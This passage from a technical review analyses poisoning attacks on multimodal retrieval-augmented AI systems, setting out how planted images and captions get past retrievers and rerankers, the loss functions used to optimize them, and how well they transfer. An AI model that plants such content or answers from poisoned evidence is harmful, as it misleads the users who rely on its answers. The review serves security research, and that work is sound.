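Such designs existed by 2023. LangChain's *Multi-Vector Retriever for RAG on tables, text, and images* (2023), a guide from a company that makes tools for building language-model applications, describes three options. The first embeds images and text together and passes both to the generator, so a false caption can reach it. The second has a model summarize each image and passes on only text. The third also searches the summaries but gives the generator the original image, and LangChain's *Multi-modal eval* implements this with GPT-4. In the last two options, the system writes the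 summary itself, so an attacker's caption does not enter it directly.

If a system uses supplied captions to rank entries but passes only the image to the generator, a false caption can still get an entry retrieved. The generator then receives the genuine image, which may even help it answer correctly.

The caption matters even less in a system that also retrieves by the image alone (w = 0 in the hybrid score). In *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker* (2024), for example, CLIP finds the images most relevant to the question, a second model reranks them, and the generator receives the top few along with the question. An attacker would have to change the image itself to mislead a system that uses only images at every stage.

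## MM-PoisonRAG puts retriever, reranker and generator in one loss

In the pipeline from *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker*, a planted image has to get past a retriever and a reranker before it can influence the generator. Ha, Zhan and colleagues (2025) designed four attacks on this kind of pipeline in *MM-POISONRAG*, which was posted in February 2025 and appeared in its final version, *MM-PoisonRAG* (2026), at ACL in July 2026. Two of the attacks plant a false image-text pair for one known question. The other two use an image meant to spoil the answer to every question. One of these two optimizes the image against the retriever, reranker and generator at once, and is the first attack described here to run joint optimization on pixels.

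### What the reranker changes

The user types a question, and CLIP shortlists the closest images without using their captions. The reranker, a vision-language model, then takes the question, one image and usually its caption, and predicts whether the image is relevant. In *MLLM Is a Strong Reranker*, the reranker's score is

r = e^(z_yes) / (e^(z_yes) + e^(z_no))

where z_yes and z_no are the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word. The system keeps the candidates with the highest r. It can also drop any candidate below a fixed value such as 0.5, even if nothing better is available.

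This splits the retrieval condition in two. If the shortlist has N places and the generator receives m entries, the attacker needs

Shortlist condition: the planted image is among the N images closest to the question

Reranking condition: its r is among the m highest on the shortlist, and above the cut-off if there is one

The shortlist condition is easier to meet than the retrieval condition was without a reranker, because N is larger than m. The harder step is now getting past the reranker, which processes the question and the image together and can pick out the detail the question is about.

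On WebQA, adding a fine-tuned reranker improved the share of genuine evidence in the top two by an average of 40% across five models. On MultimodalQA (MMQA), three of the five rerankers put the genuine evidence in the top two for 98% of questions, which matched CLIP's rate for the top 20. A good reranker therefore gives an attacker's content stronger competition, because it moves the genuine image up the list.

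### Four attacks by level of access

Ha and colleagues call the question-specific attacks localized poisoning and the universal ones globalized poisoning. The table takes its counts of planted entries from the ACL version, which corrects earlier figures.

| Attack | Parameters the attacker needs | Target | Planted entries | What the attacker optimizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible false pair | None | One question | 1 | Nothing |
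| Optimized false pair | Retriever | One question | 1 | The image, for similarity to the question |
| Retriever-only universal image | Retriever | Every question | 5 | The image, for similarity to all questions |
| Three-model universal image | Retriever, reranker and generator | Every question | 1 | The image, for all three models |

To make a plausible false pair, the attacker picks a wrong answer, writes a caption that supports it and generates a matching picture. For the question about the Port Ellery roof, the pair could be a picture of the lighthouse with a green roof and a caption that calls the roof green. The generated picture supports the false claim, whereas in MM-MEPA the genuine picture may contradict it.

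The optimized version starts from the same pair and adjusts the image's pixels to raise the cosine similarity between the image and question embeddings, leaving the caption unchanged. This is again split construction, much like the clean-label version of Poisoned-MRAG.

### Retriever access more than doubles the success rate

Ha and colleagues tested the attacks on questions from MMQA and WebQA that need an image to answer. The generator received one image-text pair for each MMQA question and two for each WebQA question. They ran the pipeline with and without a reranker, and in one setting the reranker received the images without their captions.

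The table shows results from an early version of the paper for MMQA, with LLaVA as the generator.

| Planted pair | Retrieved, no reranker | False answer given, no reranker | Retrieved after image-only reranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimized | 36.0% | 22.4% | 43.2% |
| Optimized against the retriever | 88.8% | 56.8% | 60.8% |

The unoptimized pair outranked the genuine image and took the only place in the context for more than a third of the questions, although the attacker had no access to any model. A generated picture of the right subject is close to the question even without optimization.

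Without a reranker, optimizing the pixels raised the end-to-end success rate by 34 points, nearly all of it from better retrieval. If the system gives the false answer only when it retrieves the pair, dividing the success rate by the retrieval rate shows how often a retrieved pair produced that answer, which was 62% of the time for the unoptimized pair and 64% for the optimized one. There is therefore no sign that optimizing for retrieval made the picture less useful as false evidence. The caption probably kept the pair persuasive, since it states the answer in words that the pixel changes can't affect.

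The ACL abstract reports success rates of up to 56% "even under restricted access". In these results, the attacker needed the retriever's parameters to reach that level. An attacker with no model access succeeded on 22% of the questions in the same setting.

### Pixels tuned to the retriever lose much of their advantage

Image-only reranking lowered retrieval of the optimized pair by 28 points and raised retrieval of the unoptimized pair by 7. The advantage from optimization shrank from 52.8 points to 17.6.

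The fall means that for at least 28% of questions, CLIP ranked the optimized image first and the reranker then chose a different one. The pixel changes exploit how CLIP's image encoder turns pixels into a vector, which doesn't in itself make the reranker more likely to answer "yes". The unoptimized pair gained because it now only had to reach the shortlist rather than come first in CLIP's ranking, and the reranker then often chose it over the genuine image.

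In an invented example of this for the Port Ellery question, the attacker plants one of two versions of the green-roofed picture, and the generator receives one image.

| Image | Cosine with the question | Reranker's probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine photo, red roof | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Generated picture, green roof | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| The same picture, optimized against CLIP | 0.42 | 0.83 |

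Without a reranker, the generated picture ranks below the genuine photo and the optimized version ranks above it. With a reranker, both versions reach the shortlist, but the generated picture now ranks above the photo because it shows the roof clearly, while the optimized version ranks below it because the pixel changes have made it slightly less convincing.

Optimization may not have made images less likely to pass the reranker in the real tests. The optimized pair did better overall, but it reached the shortlist more often. Suppose it reached the shortlist for nearly every question, so that the reranker kept about 61% of the optimized images it received. If the unoptimized images reached the shortlist for fewer than 71% of questions, the reranker kept a larger share of them than of the optimized images. If they reached it more often than that, the reranker kept a smaller share.

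Further tests in the ACL version show a steeper fall. The system retrieved optimized images for every question without a reranker, but for only 42% to 56% of questions with image-only reranking. The low end is about the same as the 43% for unoptimized pairs in the early results, so optimizing against the retriever may help very little in some setups.

In a targeted attack, a natural way to get a high score from the reranker is to plant a picture that clearly answers the question. Such a picture also makes the generator more likely to produce the attacker's answer, so the two goals tend to be compatible.

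### The same problem in text-only systems

Nie and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for text. They found that existing poisoning attacks become much weaker after reranking, even when the poisoned documents score highly in the first search. They attribute this to rerankers preferring short, coherent passages that answer the question, while earlier attacks spread their similarity to the query over a whole document.

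Their attack adds the reranker to the objective. It maximizes

λ₁ · retriever score + λ₂ · reranker score + λ₃ · coherence − λ₄ · boundary sensitivity

The coherence term rewards text whose words stay close to the question in meaning. Boundary sensitivity is the change in similarity when the start and end of a chunk shift by a random amount. Unlike the objective in the three-model attack by Ha and colleagues, this one has no term for the generator. The passage states the false answer directly, and the attack relies on the generator to repeat it.

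It also requires less knowledge of the target system. The attacker uses open models from the same family as the target's, or sends text to a reranker and estimates gradients from the scores it returns. This lets the attacker optimize for a reranker without access to its parameters, at least for text.

They also estimate that rerankers reliably promote a document's best chunk only when it keeps at least 70% of the document's similarity to the question. With 128-token chunks, every document from PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and a third attack fell below that level, compared with 7% of documents from the new attack. But the similarity comes from the retriever's scores, so this comparison mainly measures damage from chunking and is only indirect evidence that the reranker would reject these chunks.

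### Why one image can match every question

A universal attack has to make an image look relevant to the models even when it isn't, because no image is relevant to every question.

The retriever part of this is easier than it sounds. As in PoisonedEye's class version, the attack has to move the image's vector towards the centre of the queries. Here the queries are typed questions and the genuine entries are images, so the modality gap keeps the genuine entries' scores low for every question.

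Suppose 100 questions have an average pairwise cosine of 0.50. By the formula given earlier, an image that pointed exactly at their centre would average

√(0.01 + 0.99 × 0.50) ≈ 0.71

In the Port Ellery example, the genuine photo scores 0.30 with its question. If other genuine photos score about the same with their questions, the planted image can score well below 0.71 and still outrank them. PoisonedEye's setting is harder for the attacker because its queries are photos, which genuine pictures can match closely.

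The universal attack moves a single image part of the way across the gap, which gives that image an advantage over the others whatever the question is about.

The reranker can still output "no" for an image unrelated to the question. The retriever-only attack may get around this by planting five entries. If they fill the shortlist, the reranker has no genuine entries to choose from. A cut-off on r could still remove all five.

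### The three-term loss

The three-model attack optimizes the image against every stage. Written as a loss to minimize, in the notation used earlier, its objective is

L(I) = λ₁ L_ret + λ₂ L_rerank + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) L_gen

with the terms

L_ret = −(1/n) Σᵢ cos(T(qᵢ), V(I))

L_rerank = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Pr("yes" | qᵢ, I, c)

L_gen = −(1/n) Σᵢ log Pr(t | qᵢ, C)

Here q₁, …, qₙ are sample questions, c is the planted caption, and C is the context that contains the planted entry. The retrieval term moves the image towards the centre of the questions. The reranking term makes the reranker more likely to mark the image as relevant to each question. The generation term makes the generator more likely to answer every question with the same useless response t, such as an apology. The attack needs gradients from all three models with respect to the same pixels.

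The terms have very different scales, so the weights don't measure how much each one influences the result. In one setting, Ha and colleagues used weights of 0.2 for the retriever, 0.3 for the reranker and 0.5 for the generator. With these weights, raising an image's average cosine from 0.20 to 0.40 would lift it above the genuine photo in the example, but would lower the total loss by only 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.04. Raising the probability of the useless response from 0.1% to 0.2% would hardly ever change the answer, but would lower the loss by 0.5 × log 2, or about 0.35, which is almost nine times as much. As with Joint-GCG, the generation gradient can therefore outweigh the retrieval gradient when the two conflict.

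The balance changes as the attack progresses. With r defined as above, the gradient of the reranking loss for one question is

∇(−log r) = −(1 − r) ∇(z_yes − z_no)

The factor 1 − r is 0.90 when the reranker gives "yes" a probability of 10%, and 0.05 when it gives 95%. The generation term shrinks similarly as the useless response becomes nearly certain. The cosine has no such factor, so the retrieval term can dominate once the other two are nearly optimized.

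This makes the weighted sum less crude, because two of its terms have less influence as the attack improves on what they measure. But the planted image has to outscore its competitors in reranking, and the loss doesn't include their scores. If the genuine image has an r of 0.97, the planted image has to exceed 0.97, and by then the reranking term has lost most of its influence.

The retriever-only attack requires λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0. Setting both weights to zero leaves only the generation term, with a weight of 1, which gives a generator-only attack. An early version of the paper incorrectly states that setting both to zero gives the retriever-only attack. Ha and colleagues dropped the statement from the ACL version.

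The mistake was probably in the description, not the experiments. Optimizing an image only for the generator would do nothing in particular to make it rank highly for any question, so such an image could hardly have produced the retrieval results that follow.

### Five entries against one

On WebQA, the retriever-only attack reduced recall of the genuine evidence to 0.0%. The three-model attack left recall at 44.9% but cut the system's accuracy to 0.4%. The retriever-only attack planted five entries and the three-model attack planted one, so the difference in recall doesn't show that adding the reranker and the generator to the loss weakened the attack on retrieval.

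The generator receives two entries for each WebQA question. Five planted entries can take both places, but a single planted entry leaves one for the highest-ranked clean entry. If that clean entry is genuine evidence, recall for the question can't be zero. Recall under a one-entry attack therefore has a minimum that depends on how often the system ranks genuine evidence first among the clean entries, and optimizing the image further can't lower that minimum.

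Recall of the genuine evidence is also a poor measure of how often the system retrieved the planted image, and the accuracy figure is more informative. In the MM-MEPA tests, LLaVA answered 38% of WebQA questions correctly with CLIP and no attack. If accuracy without an attack was similar here, and the system answered normally whenever it did not retrieve the planted image, then an accuracy of 0.4% means it failed to retrieve that image for only about 1% of questions. The three-model image therefore probably met the retrieval condition almost every time.

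The accuracy figure also shows that genuine evidence did not protect the system. At least 44.9% of questions must have had some genuine evidence in the context, since recall for any one question can't exceed 100%. The generator answered fewer than 1% of those questions correctly, even if all its correct answers came from them.

The generation term is the most likely cause of this collapse, though the planted caption may contribute. Losing the genuine evidence would not be enough. In the MM-MEPA tests, LLaVA's accuracy on WebQA rose only slightly when the system found the evidence far more often. An image that only displaces the evidence should therefore leave many answers correct, but almost none were correct under the three-model attack.

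Separating the effect of the loss from the effect of the number of entries would require running each attack with one entry and with five. The comparison is fairer on MMQA, even with one entry each, because the generator receives only one pair, so a single planted entry can displace all the evidence.

According to the ACL abstract, globalized poisoning reduces accuracy to 0% with "just one poisoned content". This must refer to the three-model attack, since only that attack plants a single entry. It requires the parameters of all three models. An attacker who has only the retriever's parameters is limited to the weaker version, which used five entries.

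### Transfer to other retrievers

According to the ACL abstract, the localized attack transfers effectively across four retrievers without further optimization. The abstract in the ICLR listing calls its transferability "superior". The paper's text names only three retrievers (CLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP) and gives the SigLIP results only in a chart.

Ha and colleagues optimized the images against CLIP and then tested them with OpenCLIP, a separately trained model of the same design. OpenCLIP retrieved the optimized pair for 52.8% of questions and the unoptimized pair for 44.8%. The optimization therefore added only 8 percentage points with OpenCLIP, compared with 52.8 in the early results with CLIP itself.

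Even the 8-point gain is uncertain. The MMQA percentages are all multiples of 0.8, which fits a test set of 125 questions, so the gain amounts to ten questions. If the two rates came from separate samples of that size, the margin of error on the difference would be about ±12 points. Testing both pairs on the same questions probably makes the comparison more precise, but the rates alone don't show by how much.

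Most of the attack's effect on OpenCLIP thus comes from the picture itself, which any competent retriever will place near the question. This effect is useful to an attacker and doesn't require a surrogate model, but it isn't transfer of the optimization. Joint-GCG's texts gave a similar result on unseen models.

The universal images lack this advantage. If their pixel changes stop working on a new retriever, they are just pictures unrelated to the question. Both abstracts claim transfer across retrievers only for the localized attack.

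The three-model attack also depends on the reranker and generator it was optimized against. It weakened sharply when Ha and colleagues ran it with different ones. The 0.4% accuracy on WebQA is therefore evidence of what an attacker can do with full access to a particular pipeline, but a poor guide to the attack's effect on other pipelines.

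## A single image without a caption, optimized for both goals

The universal images in MM-PoisonRAG still have captions, which can contribute to the attack. Shereen and colleagues attack systems whose knowledge base stores images of document pages without any text field. The retriever compares the user's typed question directly with each page image, and the generator answers from the retrieved page image. A planted image therefore has to influence both models with the same pixels.

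Shereen and colleagues posted the paper in April 2025, revised it twice that year, and published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) in 2026. Some of the results changed considerably between versions. They started from one page per dataset and ran 500 PGD steps in a 2025 version, but started from five different images and ran 250 steps in the TMLR version.

### Two losses on the same pixels

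Let Q⁺ be the target questions and Q⁻ the other questions the attacker has collected. The attack minimizes

L(I) = λ_R L_ret + λ_G L_gen

where, in the 2025 version,

L_ret = Σ_{q ∈ Q⁺} (1 − S(q, I)) − Σ_{q ∈ Q⁻} (1 − S(q, I))

L_gen = −Σ_{q ∈ Q⁺ ∪ Q⁻} log Pr(a(q) | q, C ∪ {I})

S is the similarity between the question and the image, and C contains the other k − 1 pages in the context. The answer a(q) is the attacker's answer if q is a target question and the correct answer otherwise.

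The first sum in L_ret pulls the image towards the target questions, and the second pushes it away from the rest, which keeps a targeted attack narrow. Suppose the cosine similarity between any two questions averages 0.50. An image that pointed exactly at one target question would score 1.00 with it and about 0.50 with the others. With CLIP, the genuine photo in the Port Ellery example scores 0.30, so 0.50 could be enough to get the image retrieved for many questions the attacker didn't intend to target. If both sums were averages, the best image would instead score about 0.70 with the target question and about zero with the others.

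But the formula uses plain sums, so 79 other questions can outweigh a single target question. A gain of 0.30 in similarity to the target would cancel out if similarity to the others rose by an average of only 0.004. The one-question attack worked anyway, so the batches of eight questions used in training presumably contained a more even mix of target and other questions.

The generation loss adds a second safeguard. If the retriever returns the image for a non-target question, the generator should still answer correctly. A universal attack targets every question, so it drops both safeguards.

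The attack simulates the context C with random pages from a sample of 10% of the knowledge base. In most tests k is one, so C is empty and the simulated context matches the real one exactly. In those tests the attack avoids the difficulty that Joint-GCG had with unknown neighbouring texts, but an image optimized to appear alone stopped working when it appeared among five pages.

The weights are λ_R = 2 and λ_G = 1. Only their ratio affects PGD, so where the two gradients have opposite signs at a pixel, the generator's gradient sets the direction of the update only if it is more than twice as large as the retriever's. The ratio of retrieval weight to generation weight is five times what it was in the MM-PoisonRAG setting described earlier.

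Shereen and colleagues chose a perturbation budget of 8/255 after their attack became almost perfect at that level in tests with CLIP and a small generator, SmolVLM. Their other retrievers were much harder to attack and might have needed a larger budget. The budget is also effectively smaller on a mostly white page, because white pixels can only get darker.

### The universal attack succeeds with one retriever out of three

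The main test collection has 1,000 pages about artificial intelligence and 100 questions, each with one relevant page. The attacker optimizes the image on 80 questions and tests it on the other 20. The target reply is a fixed refusal to answer.

Besides CLIP, Shereen and colleagues tested two newer retrievers built on vision-language models. GME represents each question or page with one vector, while ColPali uses many. The table gives the 2025 version's results with two generators, SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL. For the last column, they made the planted image the only page in the context.

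| Retriever | Relevant page ranked first, no attack | Planted image ranked first | Planted image in the top five | Exact target reply with the image in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ColPali | 66% | 0% | 10% | 5% (SmolVLM), 100% (Qwen2.5-VL) |
| GME | 58% | 0% | 25–35% | 100% |

With CLIP, one nearly unchanged page disabled the whole system. With GME, the attack produced an image that would have stopped the generator from answering any question, but the generator would never have received it because the retriever returned only one page.

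An image with a true success rate of 10% would miss all 20 questions about one time in eight, so zero out of 20 does not mean that success is impossible. The TMLR version has more data on a second collection, made up of restaurant companies' sustainability reports. There the planted image ranked first for 71% to 73% of questions with CLIP, 4% to 5% with ColPali and none with GME, so the order of difficulty is much the same.

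The results don't suggest that the generation goal caused the failures with ColPali and GME. With GME, the target reply appeared word for word every time, so the generation gradient had probably shrunk and left most of the updates to the retrieval goal, but the image still didn't rank first.

Zhuang, Khramtsova and colleagues (2025), in *Document Screenshot Retrievers are Vulnerable to Pixel Poisoning Attacks*, optimized page images for retrieval alone, and their results support this reading. On the same pages about artificial intelligence, ColPali put their image in the top five for 12% of questions, close to the 10% above. Their attack was easier in that the pixels could change without a fixed limit, but harder in that they optimized the image on questions about Wikipedia. On unseen questions about Wikipedia, ColPali ranked the image first for 10% and in the top ten for 26%. A universal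 image for ColPali therefore seems hard to make even when retrieval is the only goal.

### The modality gap as an explanation

Shereen and colleagues attribute the difference between retrievers to the modality gap. They plotted the embeddings with UMAP, which reduces vectors to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. CLIP's embeddings of questions and pages form separate clusters, so one image's embedding can move towards all the questions at once, as in MM-PoisonRAG's universal attacks. With ColPali and GME, questions and pages mix, and no single region is close to every question.

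*Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) gives numbers for this argument, using ImageBind, a model that embeds text, images and audio in one space. Two random texts in that space have an average cosine of 0.219, so by the formula used for PoisonedEye, the centre of the texts should have an average cosine of about √0.219, or 0.47, with them. The measured value was 0.454. The attack moved an unrelated image most of the way to the centre, where its average cosine with all captions was 0.392, higher than the 0.311 that a genuine image averages with its own caption.

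That image ranked first for 85% of 25,000 captions, although the researchers had optimized it on only 100, with a budget of 16/255. When the queries were images instead of captions, so that no gap separated queries from entries, an image made with the same method ranked first for 5.5% of them. The two tests used different photo collections, but they are still better evidence than a UMAP plot because they used the same encoder and budget.

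The plots are weak evidence. UMAP distorts distances, and the researchers had to use a different distance measure for ColPali because it has no single vector per page. Newer models can still have a gap. *Fill the Gap* (2025) found that images and texts form separate clusters in several recent models. *Adapting MLLMs for Nuanced Video Retrieval* (2025) found a clear gap in Qwen2-VL, which GME's developers started from, and used fine-tuning to reduce it in similar models. If GME has little gap, its retrieval training is the likely reason.

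Another, simpler explanation is that a planted image has weak competition because CLIP is bad at finding document pages. It ranks the relevant page first for only 21% of questions. This probably contributes, but it can't be the full explanation. In tests by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, the encoder with the worst ordinary retrieval, AudioCLIP, was also the one their universal image fooled least often, at 62%.

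A direct test would shift CLIP's image vectors to close the modality gap, then run the attack again. It would also have to measure ordinary retrieval performance, because *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) reports that earlier attempts to narrow the gap after training sometimes made models perform worse.

### ColPali's similarity measure

ColPali could also resist universal images because of how it computes similarity. It has a vector for each word (strictly, token) of the question, q₁, …, q_m, and a vector for each patch of the page, d₁, …, d_n. *Argus-Retriever* (2026) gives the standard formula, called MaxSim:

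MaxSim(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ qᵢ · dⱼ

The retriever matches each word of the question to its best-fitting patch and sums the match scores. A relevant page needs only a few patches that fit the question well, while a universal image would need patches that fit every word of every question.

Shereen and colleagues repeated the universal attack with three other similarity measures in place of MaxSim. AvgSim averages over all patches instead of taking the maximum, SoftMaxSim uses a softmax, and CosAvg averages the query vectors and the image vectors separately, then takes the cosine of the two averages. ColPali normally encodes a page together with a short text prompt, so they also tested ColPali without the prompt. The results below are the shares of questions for which the planted image ranked first.

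| ColPali's input for a page | MaxSim | AvgSim | SoftMaxSim | CosAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page and prompt | 0% | 25% | 15% | 5% |
| Page only | 0% | 25% | 5% | 5% |

It may seem odd that AvgSim and CosAvg differ, since both rely on averages. With q̄ and d̄ for the average vectors,

AvgSim = m q̄ · d̄

CosAvg = q̄ · d̄ / (‖q̄‖ ‖d̄‖)

For a given question, the two rankings differ only in that CosAvg divides by ‖d̄‖, the length of the page's average vector. On an ordinary page the patches show different things, so their vectors partly cancel out and ‖d̄‖ is small. If an attacker makes all of an image's patch vectors point the same way, ‖d̄‖ is close to 1, which raises the image's AvgSim score but not its CosAvg score.

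In an invented example, a question has three words. For each word, the genuine page has a patch that fits it well (scores of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.90), but the average score across all words and patches is only 0.20. All the patches of the planted image lie at one compromise point that scores 0.55 with each word. The length ‖q̄‖ is 0.80 for the question, and ‖d̄‖ is 0.30 for the genuine page.

| Entry | MaxSim | AvgSim | CosAvg |
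|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine page | 2.60 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Planted image | 1.65 | 1.65 | 0.69 |

The planted image wins only under AvgSim, which fits the pattern in the real results. However, with 20 questions, 25% is five questions and 5% is one, so the difference between AvgSim and CosAvg could easily be chance. ColPali was also trained with MaxSim, so any other measure probably ranks the genuine pages worse, which would help the planted image without making the attack stronger.

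Shereen and colleagues conclude that the measure is partly responsible for ColPali's robustness, which seems about right. But the measure can't explain the results with GME, which uses a single vector and ordinary cosine similarity and still never ranked the universal image first.

### Five questions at once

An attack can also target a small group of questions, rather than one question or all of them. Shereen and colleagues tried to make one image produce the same answer to the first question in the collection and its four nearest neighbours. The 2025 version reports these results with SmolVLM. The last column is the average similarity between the response and the attacker's answer when the image is in the context.

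| Retriever | Questions with the image ranked first | Similarity to the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 5 of 5 | 1.000 |
| ColPali | 5 of 5 | 0.098 |
| GME | 3 of 5 | 1.000 |

The image achieved both goals only with CLIP. With ColPali, it met the retrieval condition for all five questions but had almost no effect on the answers. With GME, it controlled the answers but failed the retrieval condition for two of the questions.

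The ColPali result looks like a conflict between the retrieval and generation goals. The image built against CLIP shows that a change within the budget can make SmolVLM give the attacker's answer to all five questions, and the image built against ColPali shows that a change can rank the page first for all five. But the search against ColPali, which optimized for both goals, found an image that met only the retrieval goal.

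That argument rests on a single run per retriever, and the contrast between the retrievers disappears in the TMLR results, where the attack usually fails at retrieval with both. Across five starting images and five questions, ColPali ranked the planted image first in only 12% to 20% of the 25 cases (three to five), and GME in 20% to 24% (five or six). ColPali's perfect retrieval in the earlier run may have been due to a lucky starting page or to the larger number of steps.

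The TMLR version contains better evidence of interference in its targeted attack on the restaurant reports. All three retrievers ranked the planted image first every time. The table shows the average similarity between the response and the attacker's answer for each generator.

| Retriever used in the loss | InternVL3 | Qwen2.5-VL | SmolVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.79 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| GME | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
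| ColPali | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The researchers placed the image in the context themselves, so the retriever could have affected the answer only through its term in the loss, when the image was being optimized. Optimizing against ColPali instead of CLIP or GME roughly halved the similarity with all three generators. The pixel changes that ColPali requires evidently interfere with those that steer the answer.

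Still, the best ColPali runs reached similarities between 0.82 and 1.00, so an image can sometimes meet both conditions if the attacker tries several starting images.

A difference of scale could also produce this result. Cosine similarity can't exceed 1, but MaxSim adds up one match score per word, so it can reach 15 for a 15-word question. The 2025 version defines S as cosine similarity without specifying how the loss handles ColPali's many vectors. If the loss used the full MaxSim sum, retrieval would have had far more than twice the weight of generation, and the answers would get worse even if the two gradients never pointed in opposite directions.

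### What would show that the losses conflict

An experiment could separate these explanations by running the attack with only the retrieval loss (λ_G = 0), with only the generation loss (λ_R = 0), and with both losses at several weight ratios. All runs would use the same starting images, questions, budget and number of steps.

| Retrieval loss alone | Generation loss alone | Both losses | Likely explanation |
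|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fail at every ratio | The goals conflict within this budget |
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Fail at 2:1, succeed at another ratio | The weights were wrong |
| Fails | Succeeds | Fail | Retrieval is too hard on its own |

Even the first outcome would not be proof, because PGD can fail to find an image that meets both goals when one exists. It would be more convincing if g_ret · g_gen also stayed clearly negative as the attack stalled. Repeating the runs with a budget of 16/255 would show whether the goals conflict only because the perturbation budget is too small.

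The loss terms that push the image away from non-target questions need to be tested separately. All 100 questions in the main collection concern artificial intelligence, so these terms also push the image away from the region where the five target questions lie. Some of the apparent conflict between retrieval and generation may therefore come from competing terms within the retrieval loss.

Zhuang and colleagues again ran the closest experiment to the retrieval-only run. They optimized pages for groups of ten similar questions, starting from 100 different pages unrelated to the questions, and reached first place with ColPali every time. So retrieval alone is feasible for a small group of questions. But they ran 3,000 steps without a fixed limit on each pixel, and nine questions in each group were variations on the tenth. The fall from 100% to between 12% and 20% could come from any of these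 differences or from the generation loss. A matched experiment would take little compute compared with the rest of the study.

### A prompted picture does as well on one question

Shereen and colleagues also tested an attack without gradients. They described the system to a commercial model (GPT-4o in the 2025 version, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the TMLR version), naming the retriever, the generator and the dataset, and had it generate a picture meant to be retrieved for the question and lead to the false answer. The attacker didn't need the parameters of the retriever or the generator. Unlike the perturbed page, this picture has no perturbation budget, so it can openly show or print the false claim.

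The 2025 version compares the two attacks as follows. Ranges cover the different models.

| Target | White-box: ranked first | White-box: similarity to target answer | Prompted: ranked first | Prompted: similarity to target answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 100% | 0.98–1.00 | 100% | 0.79–1.00 |
| Two questions, two answers | 50–100% | 0.53–1.00 | 0–50% | 0.67–0.85 |
| Five questions, one answer | 60–100% | 0.10–1.00 | 20–40% | about 0 |
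| All questions | 0–100% | 0.05–1.00 | 0% | about 0 |

On one question, full access to the models gave the attacker almost no advantage. A response that scores 0.90 may well make the same false claim in other words, so the white-box attack's near-perfect similarity partly reflects a match in exact wording. Two images in the TMLR version, one from each image generator, also ranked first with GME and led SmolVLM to give responses with similarities of 0.87 and 0.70.

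This comparison uses only the first question in the dataset as its target. Testing it on three retrievers and two generators gives six results, but they all depend on whether that question happens to be easy. A 100% success rate here means that the attack succeeded on one question under six conditions.

The prompted attack gets worse as the number of questions grows. In the TMLR results for two questions with different answers, its pictures ranked first 40% to 50% of the time, or for about one of the two. A picture plainly about one subject will match a question about that subject, but it can't depict the subject of every question. The white-box attack has its main advantage when there are many questions, because its pixel changes don't have to depict anything. With CLIP, a page that looks irrelevant to a person can have an embedding close to that of every question.

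The two attacks also differ in what a person would notice. The perturbed page looks almost identical to the original and contains no false claim that a reader could check. The prompted picture has to show its claim to the generator, so anyone who looks at it can see the claim too. Vis-Poison, by Liang and colleagues, also uses no gradients and plants one image per question, but its images are meant to look natural.

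### Pixel changes don't transfer to other models

In the 2025 version, images optimized against surrogates did not transfer usefully to other models. A universal image built against CLIP and SmolVLM never reached the top five results with ColPali, and did so for only 5% of questions with GME. When the system paired CLIP with Qwen2.5-VL, retrieval still worked because the retriever was the same, but the responses had no similarity to the target reply (−0.02).

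For one target question, changing the generator lowered the similarity from nearly 1.00 to between 0.37 and 0.60. An ordinary answer on the same subject might score about the same. The retrieval figures from this test are hard to interpret and probably describe the wrong set of questions. They are all multiples of 5%, which is possible with 20 test questions but not with one target question, and they include zeros for images built against CLIP and tested on CLIP.

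In the TMLR abstract, Shereen and colleagues describe these systems as robust to black-box attacks in the universal setting. That robustness may depend on how much the target model differs from the surrogates used to build the image. In the tests by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, universal images built on surrogates ranked first for 77% of captions with ImageBind and 76% with one version of OpenCLIP, but for only 0.2% with AudioCLIP and 0.1% with another version of OpenCLIP. The first two models gave almost identical results throughout the study, so they may share much of their image and text encoding. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on whether the attacker guesses the right family of models.

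An attacker who optimizes against several models at once has less need to guess which ones the target system uses. Summing the losses for two or three retrievers and for both generators had little benefit in the universal attack.

| Retrievers in the loss | Ranked first with CLIP | Ranked first with GME | Ranked first with ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each one separately | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| CLIP and GME | 90% | 0% | Not tested |
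| CLIP, GME and ColPali | 25% | 0% | 0% |

Adding GME did little harm to the attack but produced no additional first-place rankings. Adding ColPali ruined the attack on CLIP and made no progress on ColPali itself. Each model adds another loss to optimize over the same pixels, so retrieval losses can interfere with each other, just as retrieval and generation losses can.

The generators were easier to combine. When the image optimized against CLIP, GME and both generators was in the context, each generator produced the exact refusal for at least 95% of questions.

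For one target question, the combined attack did much better. An image optimized against CLIP, GME and both generators ranked first with each retriever and produced the attacker's answer with each generator. When ColPali was added to the optimization, the image ranked first with CLIP and ColPali but only in the top five with GME. An attacker who has narrowed the target down to a few public models could therefore cover several of them with one image. Each image was tested only on models included in its loss, so these results don't show that optimizing against more models helps against a model the attacker has never seen.

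## Vis-Poison edits the evidence in an image without model access

Vis-Poison, which Liang and colleagues published in August 2026, is a black-box attack. Like the prompted pictures in Shereen and colleagues' tests, it needs no gradients. The attacker plants one altered photograph per question and writes no caption or other text. Liang and colleagues tested the attack on 1,260 questions.

### A genuine photo with one detail changed

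The attack starts from a genuine image that answers the question. For the question about the Port Ellery roof, the attacker would take a photo of the lighthouse and edit the roof to look green, leaving the tower, the harbour and the sky unchanged. The unchanged parts keep the photo relevant to the question, which meets the retrieval condition, and the green roof supplies the false answer.

This amounts to split construction inside a single image, with most of the picture serving retrieval and a small part serving generation. Neither part needs a gradient, because a real photo of the right subject already scores well in retrieval, and an image editor can change a detail such as the colour of a roof.

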